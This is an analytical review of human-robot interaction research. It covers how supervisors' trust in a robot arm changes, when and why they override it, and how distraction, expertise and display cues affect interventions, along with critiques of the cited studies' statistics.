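A supervisor who has never seen the arm work can only guess how reliable it is. After a few dozen attempts she can judge it by its record, but the record is incomplete because whenever she overrides the arm, she doesn't see whether it would have succeeded. Mangalindan and colleagues designed their grocery-aisle experiment to track how this record changes people's willingness to rely on the robot.

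The researchers recruited 39 first- and second-year college students, mostly from outside engineering, and excluded six for problems such as constantly checking their phones or not following the instructions. The remaining 33 each completed 71 trials, 41 easy and 30 hard. Before the trials, they watched a video of the robot working and practised, occasionally interrupting the arm to get used to the joystick. The researchers told them that their pay, up to $15, would depend on performance, and revealed only afterwards that everyone would get the full amount. This gave the students more reason to care about the points than a flat payment would have.

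Studies of trust in robots often compare a block of trials in which the robot is reliable with one in which it isn't. In the grocery aisle, the arm was equally reliable throughout, and chance determined which attempts failed. A student who overrode more often after a failure was reacting to bad luck, but she couldn't have known that. About one student in 16 would see the arm fail on the first two hard attempts she let run, and might reasonably conclude it couldn't handle obstacles.

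### Two levels of trust

The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and affects what people do. Here the state is whether the student's trust is high or low at the start of each trial. If the robot tries to collect the can by itself, the probability that she lets it continue depends on her trust and the difficulty of the trial. The probability that her trust changes level before the next trial depends on the difficulty and on whether the trial went well or badly. An algorithm searches for the single set of probabilities, shared by all 33 students, that best accounts for the recorded choices.

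On hard attempts, the estimated probability that a supervisor relies on the arm is 0.94 when trust is high and 0.43 when it is low. On easy attempts, where the path is clear, trust makes almost no difference: the probabilities are 1 and 0.97. Combined with these estimates, the overall override rate of 18.48% on hard attempts implies that trust was low on about a quarter of those attempts, and that these low-trust attempts accounted for about three-quarters of the overrides.

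A single choice on a hard attempt can therefore reveal a lot. The estimated chance that a student begins with high trust is 0.82. If her first trial is hard and she overrides the arm, the chance that her trust was high drops to

(0.82 × 0.06) / (0.82 × 0.06 + 0.18 × 0.57) ≈ 0.32

If she lets the arm continue, it rises to about 0.91.

The last step is to work out how the result changes her trust. The model has these probabilities:

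| What happens in the trial | High trust falls | Low trust rises |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the arm succeeds | 0 | 0 |
| Easy: the arm fails or the student overrides it | 0.71 | 0 |
| Easy: the robot asks for help | 0 | 0 |
| Hard: the arm succeeds | 0 | 0.64 |
| Hard: the arm fails or the student overrides it | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Hard: the robot asks for help | 0 | 0.13 |

A failure on an easy shelf reduces trust more than a failure on a hard one, and only a success on a hard shelf does much to restore it. Both results make sense if people take difficulty into account. They can't blame a difficult task when the arm drops a can from an open shelf, and they learn little from another success there about how it will handle an obstacle.

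The estimates for easy failures rest on little data, because the arm failed on only about 36 easy attempts in the whole experiment. Mangalindan and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.19 for the 0.71 figure and 0.07 for the 0.33 figure. The gap between these two figures is just under twice its combined uncertainty, which suggests a difference but doesn't establish one. The 0.64 figure has an uncertainty of 0.27.

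The paper's formula for these uncertainties is also missing an inverse. The researchers use the Laplace approximation, which estimates precision from how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. If H is the matrix of second derivatives there, the standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal of (−H)⁻¹. The paper prints √diag(−H), which would make the uncertainty grow with more data. For a rate of 50% measured over 100 trials, the correct formula gives 0.05 and the printed one gives 20. The published values run from 0.00 to 0.56 and tend to be largest for rare events, so the researchers probably took the inverse but left it out of the text. Even with the inverse, the approximation is poor for probabilities near 0 or 1, where many of these estimates lie.

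### What counts as a bad experience?

The model codes every override as a bad experience, so in the model an override has the same effect on trust as a failure that the student watched. The hard trials contained about 120 overrides and 135 failures, and the probability of 0.33 blends the two. That figure would be misleading if watching the arm drop a can affects people differently from taking over before it tries.

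The coding also affects the running estimate of trust. The paper's updating formula uses a trial's result but not the student's choice, so the chance of high trust in the example above falls from 0.82 to 0.57 after either a failure or an override. If the formula also used the choice, the chance would be 0.62 after a failure and 0.30 after an override.

A later model does separate the two. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 11 students supervise a similar robot while they did a second task on another screen. The students rated their trust on an 11-point scale after each of 60 trials. The researchers modelled trust as a number that changes after every trial:

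new trust = 0.92 × old trust + effect of the event + random noise

The 0.92 means that 92% of trust carries over. Each of seven events then adds or subtracts a fixed amount. For a student whose trust stands at 7, the carry-over is 6.44, and the average result of each event is as follows:

| Event | Effect | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard success | +0.78 | 7.22 |
| Easy success | +0.76 | 7.20 |
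| Request for help on a hard task | +0.52 | 6.96 |
| Request for help on an easy task | +0.26 | 6.70 |
| Override | −0.12 | 6.32 |
| Easy failure | −0.38 | 6.06 |
| Hard failure | −0.43 | 6.01 |

In the linear model, as in the hidden-state model, successes raise trust, and failures and overrides lower it. But the two models differ in how difficulty affects these changes. In the linear model, an easy success raises trust almost as much as a hard one, and an easy failure lowers it about as much as a hard one. This may be because the linear model uses ratings, while the hidden-state model uses choices. Students hardly ever override easy attempts, so if an easy success raises their trust, that can only affect their choices once they reach a hard shelf. A student might also feel a little better about the robot after each easy success without becoming more willing to let it reach past an obstacle.

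In the linear model, an override reduces trust less than a failure does, even though the average trust rating was lower after an override (6.17) than after a failure (6.6). This is probably because students who override already trust the robot less, and the linear model accounts for their previous trust level while the raw averages don't.

Comparing successes with failures is easier because chance decides how an attempt ends once the student lets it run, so the average ratings after each should differ only because of the result. On hard tasks the average was 7.36 after a success and 6.68 after a failure, a difference of 0.68. The linear model gives a difference of 1.21, so it may exaggerate how much one result matters. On easy tasks the observed difference of 1.02 is closer to the model's 1.14. With only 11 students, some of the mismatch could be noise.

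### Do requests for help repair trust?

Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that a robot can increase trust by asking for help on a hard task, because a supervisor who doubts the robot may see the request as caution. This would be useful if true, since the robot has more control over when it asks for help than over whether it succeeds.

The evidence that a request on a hard task repairs trust is weak. In the hidden-state model, such a request restores low trust with probability 0.13, with a stated uncertainty of 0.17, so the data are compatible with both no repair and a fairly large effect. The estimate is also almost the same as the 0.12 for a hard failure or an override, neither of which is a plausible way to repair trust.

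By the model's own estimates, trying is more likely to restore trust than asking. At low trust the supervisor lets a hard attempt run 43% of the time, and it then succeeds with probability 0.75. Adding up the possible results gives

0.43 × (0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.12) + 0.57 × 0.12 ≈ 0.29

This is more than twice the figure for a request, even though it includes the attempts that the supervisor overrides.

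In the linear model, a request for help raises trust only when trust is below a certain level. Mangalindan and Srivastava interpret the positive coefficients for both kinds of request as evidence that asking can help repair and increase trust. But trust also loses 8% of its value in every trial, so an event raises it only if the event's coefficient is larger than that loss. For a request on a hard task, this happens when trust is below 0.52 / 0.08, or 6.5, and for a request on an easy task, when it is below 3.25. A student whose trust is at 7 ends up slightly lower after the robot asks for help with a hard can, while a student at 4 moves up to 4.20. If the robot had instead succeeded on a hard can, the second student's trust would have risen to 4.46.

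Because the robot asked for help at random, the experiment also allows a comparison of trust ratings without a model. The average rating was 6.98 after the robot asked for help on hard tasks and about 7.0 to 7.1 after it attempted hard tasks by itself, depending on how many of those attempts the students overrode. Trust was therefore about the same on average, though asking for help could still have repaired trust among the most distrustful students.

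Requests are better justified as a way to avoid losing trust. In the hidden-state model, high trust always stays high after a request on a hard task, with an uncertainty of 0.06. When the robot attempts a hard task, high trust falls about 10% of the time, counting both failures and overrides.

### How distrust can sustain itself

A supervisor who distrusts the arm overrides it more often, and each override prevents a success that might have changed her mind. In the hidden-state model, a distrustful supervisor has a 51% chance of returning to high trust if she lets a hard attempt run, compared with 12% if she overrides it. Her trust would recover after about two hard attempts on average if she let them all run, and after more than eight if she overrode them all. At the estimated rate, where she lets 43% of them run, recovery takes about three and a half.

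These students could therefore regain trust in the arm, because they still let it try on many hard attempts when their trust was low. A supervisor facing a worse penalty for failure might override nearly everything and learn much less. People almost never override easy attempts, but in this model those attempts don't restore trust.

In the linear model, five easy successes in a row would lift a student's trust from 4 to about 5.9. Whether distrust lasts depends on whether people who watch the arm do easy things well come to trust it with hard ones, and the two models disagree about that. An experiment could test more directly whether distrust lasts by showing some supervisors how the attempts they overrode would have ended, then comparing their later choices with those of supervisors who never found out.

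*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication, though it comes from the same group and used a hospital delivery robot instead of an arm. The researchers recruited 19 people online and analysed data from 16. In each of 60 trials, participants either let the robot deliver medicine autonomously or steered it by remote control. The researchers fitted the same kind of two-level model. A successful autonomous delivery restored low trust with probability 0.21, while steering the robot never restored it. At low trust, people let the robot deliver autonomously about half the time, so successes would restore trust in roughly one in 13 low-trust trials.

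High trust fell to low with probability 0.86 after a participant steered the robot, compared with 0.12 to 0.33 after a failed delivery, depending on how the robot accounted for the failure. It is strange that steering the robot should harm trust more than seeing it fail. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people who choose manual control lack confidence in the robot. But the model infers trust from the same choices it is used to explain. If people steer the robot several times in a row for any reason, the model can fit the streak only by moving them to the state in which steering is common, which is the state labelled low trust.

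The scoring gave participants a good reason to keep steering. A manual delivery earned 30 points, a successful autonomous delivery earned 50, and a failed one lost 100. With a 75% success rate, an autonomous delivery earned 12.5 points on average, and the robot would have had to succeed more than 87% of the time to beat manual control. A participant who worked this out would steer every time, which would look like a permanent loss of trust. This objection applies less to the grocery results because letting the arm try was the better choice there, but habits could produce streaks of overrides in that experiment too.

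### Is the hidden state really trust?

The algorithm sorts choices into two states, and one is called "high trust" only because the researchers gave it that name. The case for the name rests on comparing the model's estimates with the students' own trust ratings, which Mangalindan and colleagues hadn't used to fit the model. They describe the estimates and ratings as "isomorphic", meaning that each rating corresponds to one value of the estimate.

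That claim is too strong. The curve has three parameters and was fitted to the median estimates for the eight ratings that students used, from 3 to 10. Individual estimates varied around those medians, particularly for middling ratings. The curve also flattens out early, with the chance of high trust rising from 46% at a rating of 3 to 81% at a rating of 5, but only to 88% at a rating of 10. The model can therefore separate students with some doubts from the rest, but it hardly distinguishes lukewarm from complete trust.

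The delivery study provides better support. Its participants used more of the scale, and Mangalindan and colleagues found a steadier rise. Their fitted curve rises from about 17% at a rating of 3 to 50% at 5 and 93% at 9. They averaged ratings and estimates over three trials at a time, which smooths out some of the variation.

Even a close match between ratings and estimates wouldn't show that trust in the broad sense drives overrides. Both respond to recent results, so they could rise and fall together even if the supervisor only keeps a rough tally of how often the arm succeeds with obstacles. That tally would be part of perceived risk, and it would explain why the hidden state matters so much more on hard attempts than on easy ones. The grocery students also rated how much they had relied on the robot. The fitted line for those answers rises from about 5 out of 10 at a trust rating of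 3 to 9.6 at a rating of 10. Comparing the two ratings avoids inferring trust from overrides, but someone who feels positive about the robot may rate both trust and reliance highly.

The model also assumes that experience affects everyone in the same way. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) allows for differences between people. In the study, 51 people supervised simulated robots searching for survivors and adjusted how widely the robots spread out. The researchers estimated separate rules for each person's trust when the robots were doing well and when they were doing badly, then grouped people by how their trust carried over from one moment to the next. They compared models fitted to individuals, to these groups and to everyone at once, and suggest that the group models may be suitable for tracking a supervisor's trust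 without asking her to rate it often. The task involved neither a robot arm nor attempts to interrupt, so the same groups may not exist among people who supervise arms.

Differences between the students could change what the grocery results mean. If trust was low on a quarter of the hard attempts, every student may have distrusted the robot for part of the hour, or a few may have distrusted it almost throughout. The estimated switches between trust levels suggest that at least some students changed their minds, but the model uses one set of probabilities for everyone, so we can't tell from it how many did. A well-timed success might restore a supervisor's trust if it has just dropped, while a supervisor who has distrusted the arm from the start may need to see many more successes.

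## What happens when the supervisor has other work?

Many supervisors will have their own work to do while a robot runs. Mangalindan and Srivastava give the example of someone picking fruit in an orchard while watching a robot do the same. To study this, they gave a second task to the 11 students whose ratings produced the linear trust model.

### A robot arm and a moving ball

The students sat at two adjacent screens. On one they supervised the arm as it collected objects from shelves, and on the other they had to keep the mouse cursor inside a moving ball for a total of 5 seconds. Their tracking score was 5 seconds divided by the time they took, as a percentage. The researchers asked for at least 75%, which meant finishing within about 6.7 seconds. Each student did 60 trials of each task. Half the shelves were hard, and the ball moved slowly in half the tracking trials and at normal speed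 in the rest.

Students reached the 75% needed for the tracking reward in 90% of the slow trials and 78% of the normal ones, but never when they overrode the arm. Overriding the arm also meant losing that reward, which was 0.25 points for a slow ball and 0.5 for a normal one. The payoffs for the arm were the same as in the grocery experiment. If a student would otherwise have been sure of the tracking points, her break-even probability falls from 0.57 to 0.54 with a slow ball and 0.50 with a normal one. The arm succeeded in 75% of hard attempts, so letting it continue was still the better choice.

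### How engagement enters the model

Mangalindan and Srivastava describe each student's engagement in the tracking task with a number from 0 to 10, which they infer from her tracking scores. An engagement of 8 corresponds to a score of about 80%. In their model, the probability that she relies on the arm in a hard attempt is

1 / (1 + e^(−(0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7)))

| Trust | Engagement | 0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7 | Probability of relying |
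|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 1.9 | 87% |
| 7 | 5 | 0.7 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.1 | 75% |

From the values in the first row, a three-point drop in engagement raises the chance of an override from 13% to 33%, while a four-point drop in trust raises it only to 25%. But average tracking scores of 82% and 89% put typical engagement between 8 and 9, so the second row describes a period of unusually poor tracking. Neither trust nor engagement matters much on easy attempts, where a student with trust of 3 and engagement of 5 still relies on the arm about 99% of the time.

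The researchers suggest that a student who concentrates on the ball pays less attention to the arm and so is more likely to let it continue. But the formula uses engagement from the previous tracking trial, which doesn't show where she was looking during the attempt. Using the previous trial partly avoids circularity, since every override ruins the tracking score of its own trial. However, an override also lowers the engagement value used for the next trial, so if some students override repeatedly for any reason, low engagement will seem to predict overrides.

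Cause and effect could also run the other way, though the estimates give this little support. Mangalindan and Srivastava propose that students who distrust the arm watch it more closely and let their tracking slip, which would fit the lower engagement they report after a bad experience with the robot. But when the arm works by itself and the ball is slow, a bad experience in the previous trial lowers the tracking score by only about 2 percentage points, and with a ball at normal speed it raises the score slightly.

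### Did the second task reduce overrides?

Mangalindan and Srivastava report an override rate of 0.095 when supervisors had a second task, compared with 0.173 in their earlier experiment without one. They suggest that dividing engagement between two tasks may explain the drop. The earlier experiment, reported in *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2023), had nine participants.

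It isn't specified whether these rates cover all attempts or only hard ones, and the answer could determine whether there was a drop at all. The 0.173 rate almost certainly covers only hard attempts. In the model fitted to those nine people, supervisors with low trust override only 54% of hard attempts and 2% of easy ones, or about 19% of all attempts. For the overall rate to be 17.3%, the nine people would have had to distrust the robot almost throughout.

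It is less clear whether the override rate of 0.095 covers all attempts or only hard ones. The average trust ratings after overrides imply that roughly nine in ten overrides happened at hard shelves. So if 0.095 covers all attempts, the rate for hard attempts was about 0.20, and the second task didn't reduce overrides. The reliance model supports the reading that 0.095 covers only hard attempts, because it gives a 10% chance of an override on a hard attempt when trust and tracking scores are average.

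If both figures are for hard attempts, they correspond to about 28 overrides in 162 attempts without the ball and 22 in 231 with it. If all attempts were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But some people override much more than others. Mangalindan and colleagues noticed in 2023 that a few participants lost trust easily and often intervened even in easy trials. If attempts by the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the 2% would rise to about 18%.

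The arm in the nine-person experiment also succeeded more often, in 83% of hard attempts. That should have led to fewer overrides, so it can't explain why people overrode the arm more. The payoffs differed slightly too. A success earned 2 points and a failure lost 3, so the break-even success rate was 0.60.

The larger grocery experiment is a closer match to the dual-task study, with the same payoffs and the same success rate on hard attempts. Its 33 students overrode 18.48% of hard attempts. However, Mangalindan and colleagues had removed some of the most distracted students from this sample, whereas the researchers in the dual-task study distracted students on purpose.

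Five more students later did both tasks in a test of a help-seeking policy. When the robot always tried by itself, they overrode 23 of 150 attempts. Half of the 150 attempts were hard. If nine in ten of the overrides were again at hard shelves, these students overrode about 28% of hard attempts, more than either group without a second task. Five people are too few to settle the question, but the result shows how much the rate can vary between small groups.

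### Were the students relying on the arm or ignoring it?

Even if the second task does reduce overrides, the reason is unclear. The students may have sensibly left a fairly reliable arm alone and stepped in only when they were seriously worried, or they may have been too busy with the ball to notice that anything was in the way.

The scores can't distinguish these explanations, because chance alone determined which hard attempts failed. About 20 of every 100 hard attempts end in a failure by the arm when the override rate is 18.5%, compared with about 23 when it is 9.5%. The lower rate allows about two more failures but also about seven more successes, so the team scores better whether the student chose to rely on the arm or never looked at it.

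Most of the overrides happened at hard shelves, although fewer than half of the arm's attempts were there. This suggests that the students who overrode the arm had usually noticed the obstacle. We know much less about what the students who didn't override it had seen.

Researchers call the second explanation complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), definitions generally agree on three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, she checks it less often than she should, and this causes performance failures. The dual-task experiment couldn't have met the last two, because relying on the arm was the better choice even at hard shelves. The students didn't know that, so they had some reason to watch the arm and learn, but ignoring it didn't lower their expected points.

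Inattention does cause problems with other kinds of automation. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Keeping a cursor on a moving ball is one such manual task. They find complacency in experts as well as beginners and conclude that simple practice doesn't overcome it, so it probably won't disappear once supervisors have spent a few weeks with the robot.

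An unreliable machine may not keep people alert enough either. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. A supervisor might therefore watch an unreliable arm more closely than a reliable one and still miss problems she would have noticed while controlling it herself.

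### Losing track of the task

A supervisor who notices a problem also needs situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people navigate with the help of an expert system, a program that encodes specialist knowledge, and then made the system fail. When their situation awareness was low, people took longer to make decisions after the failure. Their level of control over the task affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought people probably lost awareness because they had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

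This suggests that a busy supervisor may override an arm too late even if she sees the gripper heading for an obstacle. Before she can steer the arm safely, she has to work out what it was reaching for, what it has already moved and how it is positioned. The grocery experiments can't measure this delay because supervisors made their choice before the attempt, and the payoffs didn't penalize a late choice.

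*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017), which concerns pilots, describes evidence that people also become worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they monitor. It adds that people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. The students in the dual-task experiment each saw about six failures in an hour-long session, which is often enough to remind anyone that the arm is fallible. A supervisor whose arm fails once a month may be much less attentive than those students were.

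### Can other work keep a supervisor alert?

A second task doesn't always make monitoring worse. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of semi-automated driving, how well drivers took over depended mainly on the hazard, not on whether they had a secondary task. Drivers with a secondary task reported a lower workload than those who only monitored. This may be because watching a car drive itself is so dull that some extra activity helps people stay engaged. Alternatively, drivers may have neglected the secondary task because they expected to have to take over, in which case they weren't doing two things at once.

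The ball might have helped the students in the same way, but all 11 had it in every trial, so there are no trials without it for comparison. It also earned them points, which gave them a reason not to neglect it.

Taking over can add more to a person's workload than supervising does. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), people placed objects with a robot arm while responding to a separate monitoring task. They controlled the arm with either a joystick or a supervisory system that they directed partly with their eyes. Workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, averaged 18.26 (SD 8.89) with the supervisory system and 32.54 (SD 17.70) with the joystick. The supervisory system was also faster, and on average the monitoring task slowed it down less. The gaze control may account for some of the advantage, but the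 results fit what happened to the students' tracking when they overrode the arm. A person who is already busy may let a doubtful attempt continue because she can't spare the attention to do the task herself.

Other recent work concerns supervisors who step in after a failure, which isn't an override. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 people worked in pairs with a nursing robot, one remotely and one on site. A method for allocating the robot's failures was designed to balance each person's recovery time without harming their main work. The study addresses who should help after the robot fails, but not whether a busy person would have noticed the failure coming.

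### What would tell the explanations apart?

An eye tracker could show whether students looked at the shelf before letting the arm continue. It would identify attempts they had plainly ignored, but could miss those where they looked at the obstacle without thinking about it. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) reports that eye movements differ between people who disengage from a supervisory task and people whose vigilance declines, which might help with those cases.

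Asking people how hard they had tried would probably reveal less. In *Lean back or lean in* (2023), people inspected products for quality either alone or with a robot partner. Both groups strongly agreed that they had put in a lot of effort, and their ratings didn't differ significantly. Questions about the task itself may work better if they separate attention from comprehension. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) cites evidence that questions about attention partly measure workload, while questions about comprehension measure something separate.

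The experiment would also need failures that a careful supervisor could see coming. In the invented example with the warning sign, a supervisor who always watched overrode the arm 35 times per 100 hard attempts and missed 5 of the 25 failures. If the ball distracted her so much that she saw only half of the attempts, she would override the arm 17 or 18 times and miss 15 failures, but about 43% of her overrides would still be needless.

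Another supervisor might watch every attempt but wait for a clearer sign before overriding, and also make 17 or 18 overrides. If that sign appears in 15 of the failing attempts and only two or three of the successful ones, she misses 10 failures and makes few needless overrides. Both supervisors have the same override rate, so researchers would need recorded runs, like those of the tunnel robot, to tell them apart.

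The same people should supervise the same arm with and without the ball, in random order and with the same payoffs. Paying them for tracking even when they override would remove the extra cost of an override. If they still overrode less often with the ball, and the eye tracker showed they had missed the warning signs, inattention would be the better explanation.

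## What cues prompt an override, and how soon?

A supervisor has to notice a warning sign early enough to stop the arm before it does damage. Suppose the arm is moving at 10 cm/s towards a glass 20 cm away and will hit it in 2 seconds. If she takes 1 second to react and the connection to the robot adds 0.5 seconds, she has 0.5 seconds to watch and decide. A sign that first appears when the gripper is within 15 cm of the glass therefore comes too late.

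Halving the arm's speed from 10 to 5 cm/s gives the supervisor five times as much spare time. At 5 cm/s the arm takes 4 seconds to reach the glass. Reaction and delay still take 1.5 seconds, which leaves 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.5 at 10 cm/s. At 20 cm/s the arm reaches the glass after 1 second, before the supervisor can stop it.

The delay depends on where the robot is. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* gives a limit of about 1 millisecond for remote handling at one research facility, and describes delays of several seconds as typical for robots in orbit or on other planets. With a delay that long, the glass would break before a stop command could arrive, so the supervisor would have to judge the attempt before it began, as in the grocery aisle.

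### Is it worth waiting for a clearer sign?

*PREFAIL* (2026), which concerns software that predicts failures when a robot lifts and places objects, uses the term "latest intervention point" for the last moment at which the robot can still avoid a failure. One of its measures divides the time of the software's alarm by the time of this deadline. The best possible score is 1, because an alarm right at the deadline keeps the robot working for as long as possible. A human supervisor should aim to step in earlier, because her reaction time varies and being slightly late could break a glass, while being slightly early does little harm.

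An override can sometimes still be in time after the robot makes contact. In the bolting study, the robot pushed a misaligned tool against a bolt 20 times with a controller that yields on contact and 20 times with a rigid one. Peak force averaged 50 newtons with the yielding controller and 163 newtons with the rigid one, which triggered a safety stop every time. A yielding arm may therefore give the supervisor a little longer to act, but probably not when it is about to knock over something like a wine glass.

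Waiting gives the robot a chance to recover by itself, and the evidence usually gets better. In the invented example, a supervisor who overrode the arm whenever the gripper came in at an odd angle earned 160 points over 100 hard attempts. Suppose she waits for a later sign that appears in the same 20 failing attempts but in only 4 of the 75 that would succeed, compared with 15 for the early sign. If she still stopped all 20 failures, she would earn 71 × 3 − 5 × 4 = 193 points. If she stopped only 11 of them in time, she would earn 71 × 3 − 14 × 4 = 157. Waiting earns more than acting on the early sign only if she stops at least 12 of the 20.

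### Novices step in earlier

Jiang and colleagues also timed the overrides in the tunnel experiment. They had built a failure into each run, and they timed each override relative to the moment the robot had been stuck there for 10 seconds. Everyone watched the same runs, so differences in timing came from the people. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who tended to give the robot more time to recover.

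The supervisor's expertise had a moderate effect on timing, accounting for 10% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis didn't explain (partial η² = 0.10). The situation affected timing more than expertise did, with a partial η² of 0.31 for the choice of tunnel.

Even the moderate effect is less certain than it looks, because this analysis also seems to treat each person's four runs as independent. It has 96 residual degrees of freedom, while a comparison of three groups among 27 people should have 24. If each person's override times had a correlation of about 0.2, the difference between the groups would no longer be significant at the 5% level. People who step in early in one tunnel probably tend to do so in the next, so a correlation of that size is quite plausible.

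Two features of the experiment may also have encouraged patience. Participants could override only once per run, which gave them a reason to save the override for a serious problem. And a vehicle stuck in a tunnel only loses time while the supervisor waits, whereas an arm moving towards a glass may break it. Experienced supervisors of robot arms may therefore be less patient than these participants were.

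### What they reacted to

After each run, the participants explained why they had stepped in. Novices mostly mentioned obvious signs: the robot had stopped, was up against a wall or had retraced its path. Experienced participants more often said they had given the robot time, then stepped in because it was exploring inefficiently. One intermediate participant had a rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

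Although novices relied on such obvious signs, they stepped in first, probably because the robot also hesitated or slowed down at other places before it reached the built-in failure. A novice could easily mistake one of these pauses for the real problem, while someone who knew the robot would expect it to start moving again.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), the expert steps in when the robot's errors within a recent window of time add up to more than a threshold. This simple rule could describe both groups. Experienced supervisors could step in later because their threshold is higher or because they count a short stall as a smaller error. The timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right. If they count stalls as smaller errors, they should react just as quickly as novices to an error they consider serious.

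The robot can also make a mistake without stopping. Near the end of the run in one tunnel, it turned into a long passage it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. This was also the tunnel where the robot did better alone, perhaps because most participants had already used their override on something that wasn't a problem.

Stepping in at the right moment also helps little if the correction is poor. Experienced participants pointed the robot away from where it had failed. Novices and intermediates often pointed it in a direction that led to detours, and in the first tunnel they sent it into a narrow passage. The robot explored less after novices stepped in than after the others did, but this could be because of where they sent it rather than when they stepped in. Running the simulation with novices' timing and experienced participants'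 waypoints would separate the two effects.

Jiang and colleagues report that the effect of expertise on waypoint placement didn't depend on the tunnel. Their F value for this interaction is 0.12, but the sums of squares in the same table give about 4.1, which would be highly significant. Novices may therefore have placed waypoints badly in some tunnels and reasonably well in others.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, about the same as experienced participants (6.8), while intermediates averaged 4.2. Eight of the 27 participants didn't provide a usable rating.

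### What the screen lets people notice

To interrupt a mistake in time, a person has to work out what the robot is doing or about to do, and then see that it doesn't fit the goal. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) separates these two steps in an experiment with a robot whose eyes provide information about its actions. The researchers measured how long 33 people took to say "stop" after the robot's software started a mistaken action. Some of this time passes before there is anything to see, so a long stop time can mean that the person was slow or that the robot gave few visible cues.

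A display could help by revealing the robot's goal earlier. Suppose the arm should collect the can but starts moving toward the glass beside it, 60 cm away. The supervisor might not be able to tell from the movement alone until the gripper is 20 cm from the glass, which leaves her 0.5 seconds to decide. If the screen drew a box around the glass at the start, she would have 4.5 seconds. The box wouldn't help if the arm were heading for the right object with a bad grasp.

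*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) tested displays of this kind with 25 people and a real arm. In a shared-control task, people steered with joysticks while the robot guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The robot either gave no information about its guess or conveyed it in one of four ways: a box around its best guess, boxes around all the candidates with its confidence in each, speech naming its best guess, or speech naming the likelier candidates.

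With any of the four displays, the robot's guess matched the person's real goal for more of the time and changed less often during a trial. Belsare and colleagues call these changes "corrective inputs", but they didn't measure people's decisions to intervene, and there was no autonomous attempt for anyone to interrupt. They also counted changes per trial, so if the displays made trials shorter, the guess had less time to change.

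The study did measure trust and preference, and people didn't always prefer or trust the displays with more information. When people put groceries on shelves, 52% preferred to see all the candidates with their confidence scores. When they sorted recycling from a cluttered table, only 16% did, and 48% preferred a single box. The single box was also the only display that significantly raised trust compared with no feedback, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, and only in the sorting task.

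People who supervise an arm that works well may choose to see less than they would need if it started to fail. In *Human Preferred Augmented Reality Visual Cues for Remote Robot Manipulation Assistance* (2023), Unni Krishnan, Lin and Li let 18 people choose which graphics to overlay on the camera image while an arm carried an object around an obstacle. When the robot did the whole task under supervision, 16 wanted to see its planned path. But 15 chose no marking of the obstacle and 14 chose no marking of the target, because they considered the markings unnecessary when the robot was dealing with both.

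Those markings could matter if the robot has misjudged where the obstacle is. Seeing the planned path go around a misplaced box on the screen would show the supervisor what was wrong, while the path alone might look fine. The participants also made their final choice after trying a set of graphics recommended by five experienced users. Many had started with markings for the obstacle and the target and dropped them only at that point. They may have learned that the markings were clutter or deferred to the recommendation.

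This study measured preference and estimated workload from pupil size, but it didn't measure overrides. The recommended graphics significantly reduced workload in shared control, but there was no such result for supervision.

The choice of camera also affects what people notice. In *Active Telepresence Assistance for Supervisory Control*, Valiton, Baez and colleagues had 14 people monitor a nursing robot as it sorted and stacked cups. Before each action, they said whether the robot was about to make a mistake, such as misaligning its gripper or picking up the wrong cup, while answering arithmetic questions. They could look through a fixed camera on the robot's head or a movable one on its free hand. Most relied on the hand camera to spot misaligned grasps, but they differed in which camera they used to spot a cup taken out of order. Someone watching one view can therefore miss a sign of a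 mistake that is visible in the other.

When the hand camera positioned itself automatically, participants decided faster and reported less mental demand, with no significant change in accuracy. When the software also chose which camera to show, they became less confident in their answers. Ten of the 14 participants preferred to choose the camera themselves and let the robot position it. Their decisions in the study resemble overrides, but the robot waited for each answer and then corrected its mistakes whatever the person said, so a slow or wrong answer did no harm.

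Software can also detect a failure and prompt the person to respond. White, Bisland and colleagues, in *Design of a High-level Teleoperation Interface* (2020), tested an interface that checked whether a cup had risen when the robot tried to pick it up. If it hadn't, a window let the person choose to try again, cancel or continue. In a pilot study, this check detected over 95% of failed grasps, but up to 30% of its alarms could be false because the robot sometimes blocked the camera's view of the marker on the cup.

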